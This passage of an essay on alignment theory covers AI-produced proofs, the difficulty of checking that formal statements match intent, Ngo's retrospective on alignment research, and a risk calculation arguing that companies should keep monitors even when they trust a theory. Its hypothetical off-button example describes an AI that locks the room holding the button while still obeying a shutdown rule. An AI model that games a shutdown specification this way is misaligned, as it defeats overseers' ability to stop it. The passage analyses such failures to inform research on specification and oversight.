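Even in mathematics, people still do some of this matching. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some ambiguously worded, and Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Thomas Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and released results on 372 of them. Of those results, 42 per cent had a complete proof in Lean. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what somebody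 meant. Many specialists know what a famous conjecture should say and can spot a mistake, but specialists may disagree about what a specification for an AI should say.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks machines can't do this part of the work. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, he writes, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He is discussing which mathematics is worth doing, and the point is stronger for alignment, where a wrong choice could hurt people who never agreed to it.

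AI mathematicians could still speed up the search for definitions by exposing bad ones. For example, a rule might require an AI to shut down within a second of somebody pressing its off button. The AI could lock the room containing the button and still obey this rule. If the rule also forbade the AI to influence whether anyone presses the button, the AI couldn't report a fault in itself, because the report might lead somebody to press the button. A theorist might need months to notice such consequences, while a machine could look for them in a hundred candidate definitions at once. This search would probably be cheap. Binder estimates that computing cost an average of $110 per solved problem, for the nine problems with usable data, although one outlier, on the equations of fluid flow, cost about $2.7 million. People would still have to decide which consequences were acceptable.

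They would also have to understand what they were accepting. In December 2026 Bhatt and Kollár, in *Resolutions*, published 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender. The code extends results like Hironaka's to settings that his proof doesn't cover, and their computer took several days to check it. They included explanations written by a language model, but don't guarantee that these are correct or describe the code properly. People can trust a checked proof without reading every line, but if it were about an AI system's safety, somebody would need to read the statement and every definition it used. A mistaken explanation could hide an assumption that makes the guarantee worthless.

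In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. He expects some to follow if people understand the new ideas, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. For alignment theory, AI has made proofs much easier to produce and has probably made good mathematical concepts easier to find, but it has done much less to help people agree on what they want.

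### No theory, or a bad one

The case for a formal theory begins with the limits of testing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) was founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields who want to specify safety properties before anyone builds a system. It argues that tests are crucial for finding failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent. Cryptographers turned vague ideas such as secrecy into definitions engineers could use, but they had the advantage that people largely agree about what a secret message is.

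In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research, Ngo writes that AI companies have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano had foreseen that this might happen and proposed to align such systems without waiting for a deeper theory. Ngo thinks the forecast was right but the research plan went wrong, because people came to accept almost any work at an AI company as alignment research. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that let a language model browse the internet. Some safety researchers worked on it partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. It became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

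Ngo now supports using agent foundations to align neural networks that companies have built without understanding them. On this view, MIRI and Christiano both overlooked the option of combining agent foundations with such networks. MIRI wanted a theory for building a different kind of AI, and Christiano wanted to do without a theory.

But the same retrospective contains a warning about theories. Christiano had proposed combining many AI systems that imitate people into a more capable system that would still be safe. Yudkowsky objected that this hid the hard part of the problem in how the systems interact. Ngo agrees, and adds that the later engineering had little to do with the theory. Researchers trained language models on human ratings of their answers. The theory provided a safety justification for this work but did not restrict it, since a far-sighted company interested only in performance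 would have done the same.

Christiano has defended this work and doubts that it mattered much to ChatGPT. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that OpenAI's own raters preferred a model trained on ratings to a model with more than 100 times as many parameters that was trained on examples. That is good evidence that ratings made the models more useful, but it doesn't show how much later a rival would have released something similar. If the work was a mistake, it is therefore uncertain how much harm it did.

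People who would rather do without a formal theory can cite how well companies have aligned their models so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", although nobody derived their behaviour from a theory of agency. But he remains very worried about future systems, and researchers disagree about how much harder those will be to align. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a weak theory could be worse than none, because it might persuade somebody to go ahead and build a superintelligence.

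The cost of a bad theory depends largely on what people stop doing once they trust it. Suppose a new AI system would do serious harm 10 per cent of the time if nobody watched it, and that monitoring prevents four-fifths of that harm, which leaves 2 per cent. A theorist offers a guarantee. If the theory is right, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, and if it is wrong, the guarantee does nothing. A company that drops its monitors because of the guarantee faces a risk, in per cent, of

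0.1t + 10(1 − t)

where t is the probability that the theory is right. This is below 2 only if t is above about 81 per cent, and none of today's theories comes close to deserving such confidence about a powerful AI. If the company keeps its monitors, a wrong theory leaves the risk at 2 per cent and a right one lowers it, so even a theory with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth having if it is cheap enough.

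Keeping the monitors only partly solves the problem, because a company that believes a guarantee may also build a more dangerous system than it otherwise would. If that system would do serious harm 30 per cent of the time without monitoring, the same monitors leave a 6 per cent risk when the theory is wrong, three times the risk the company faced before it had a theory.
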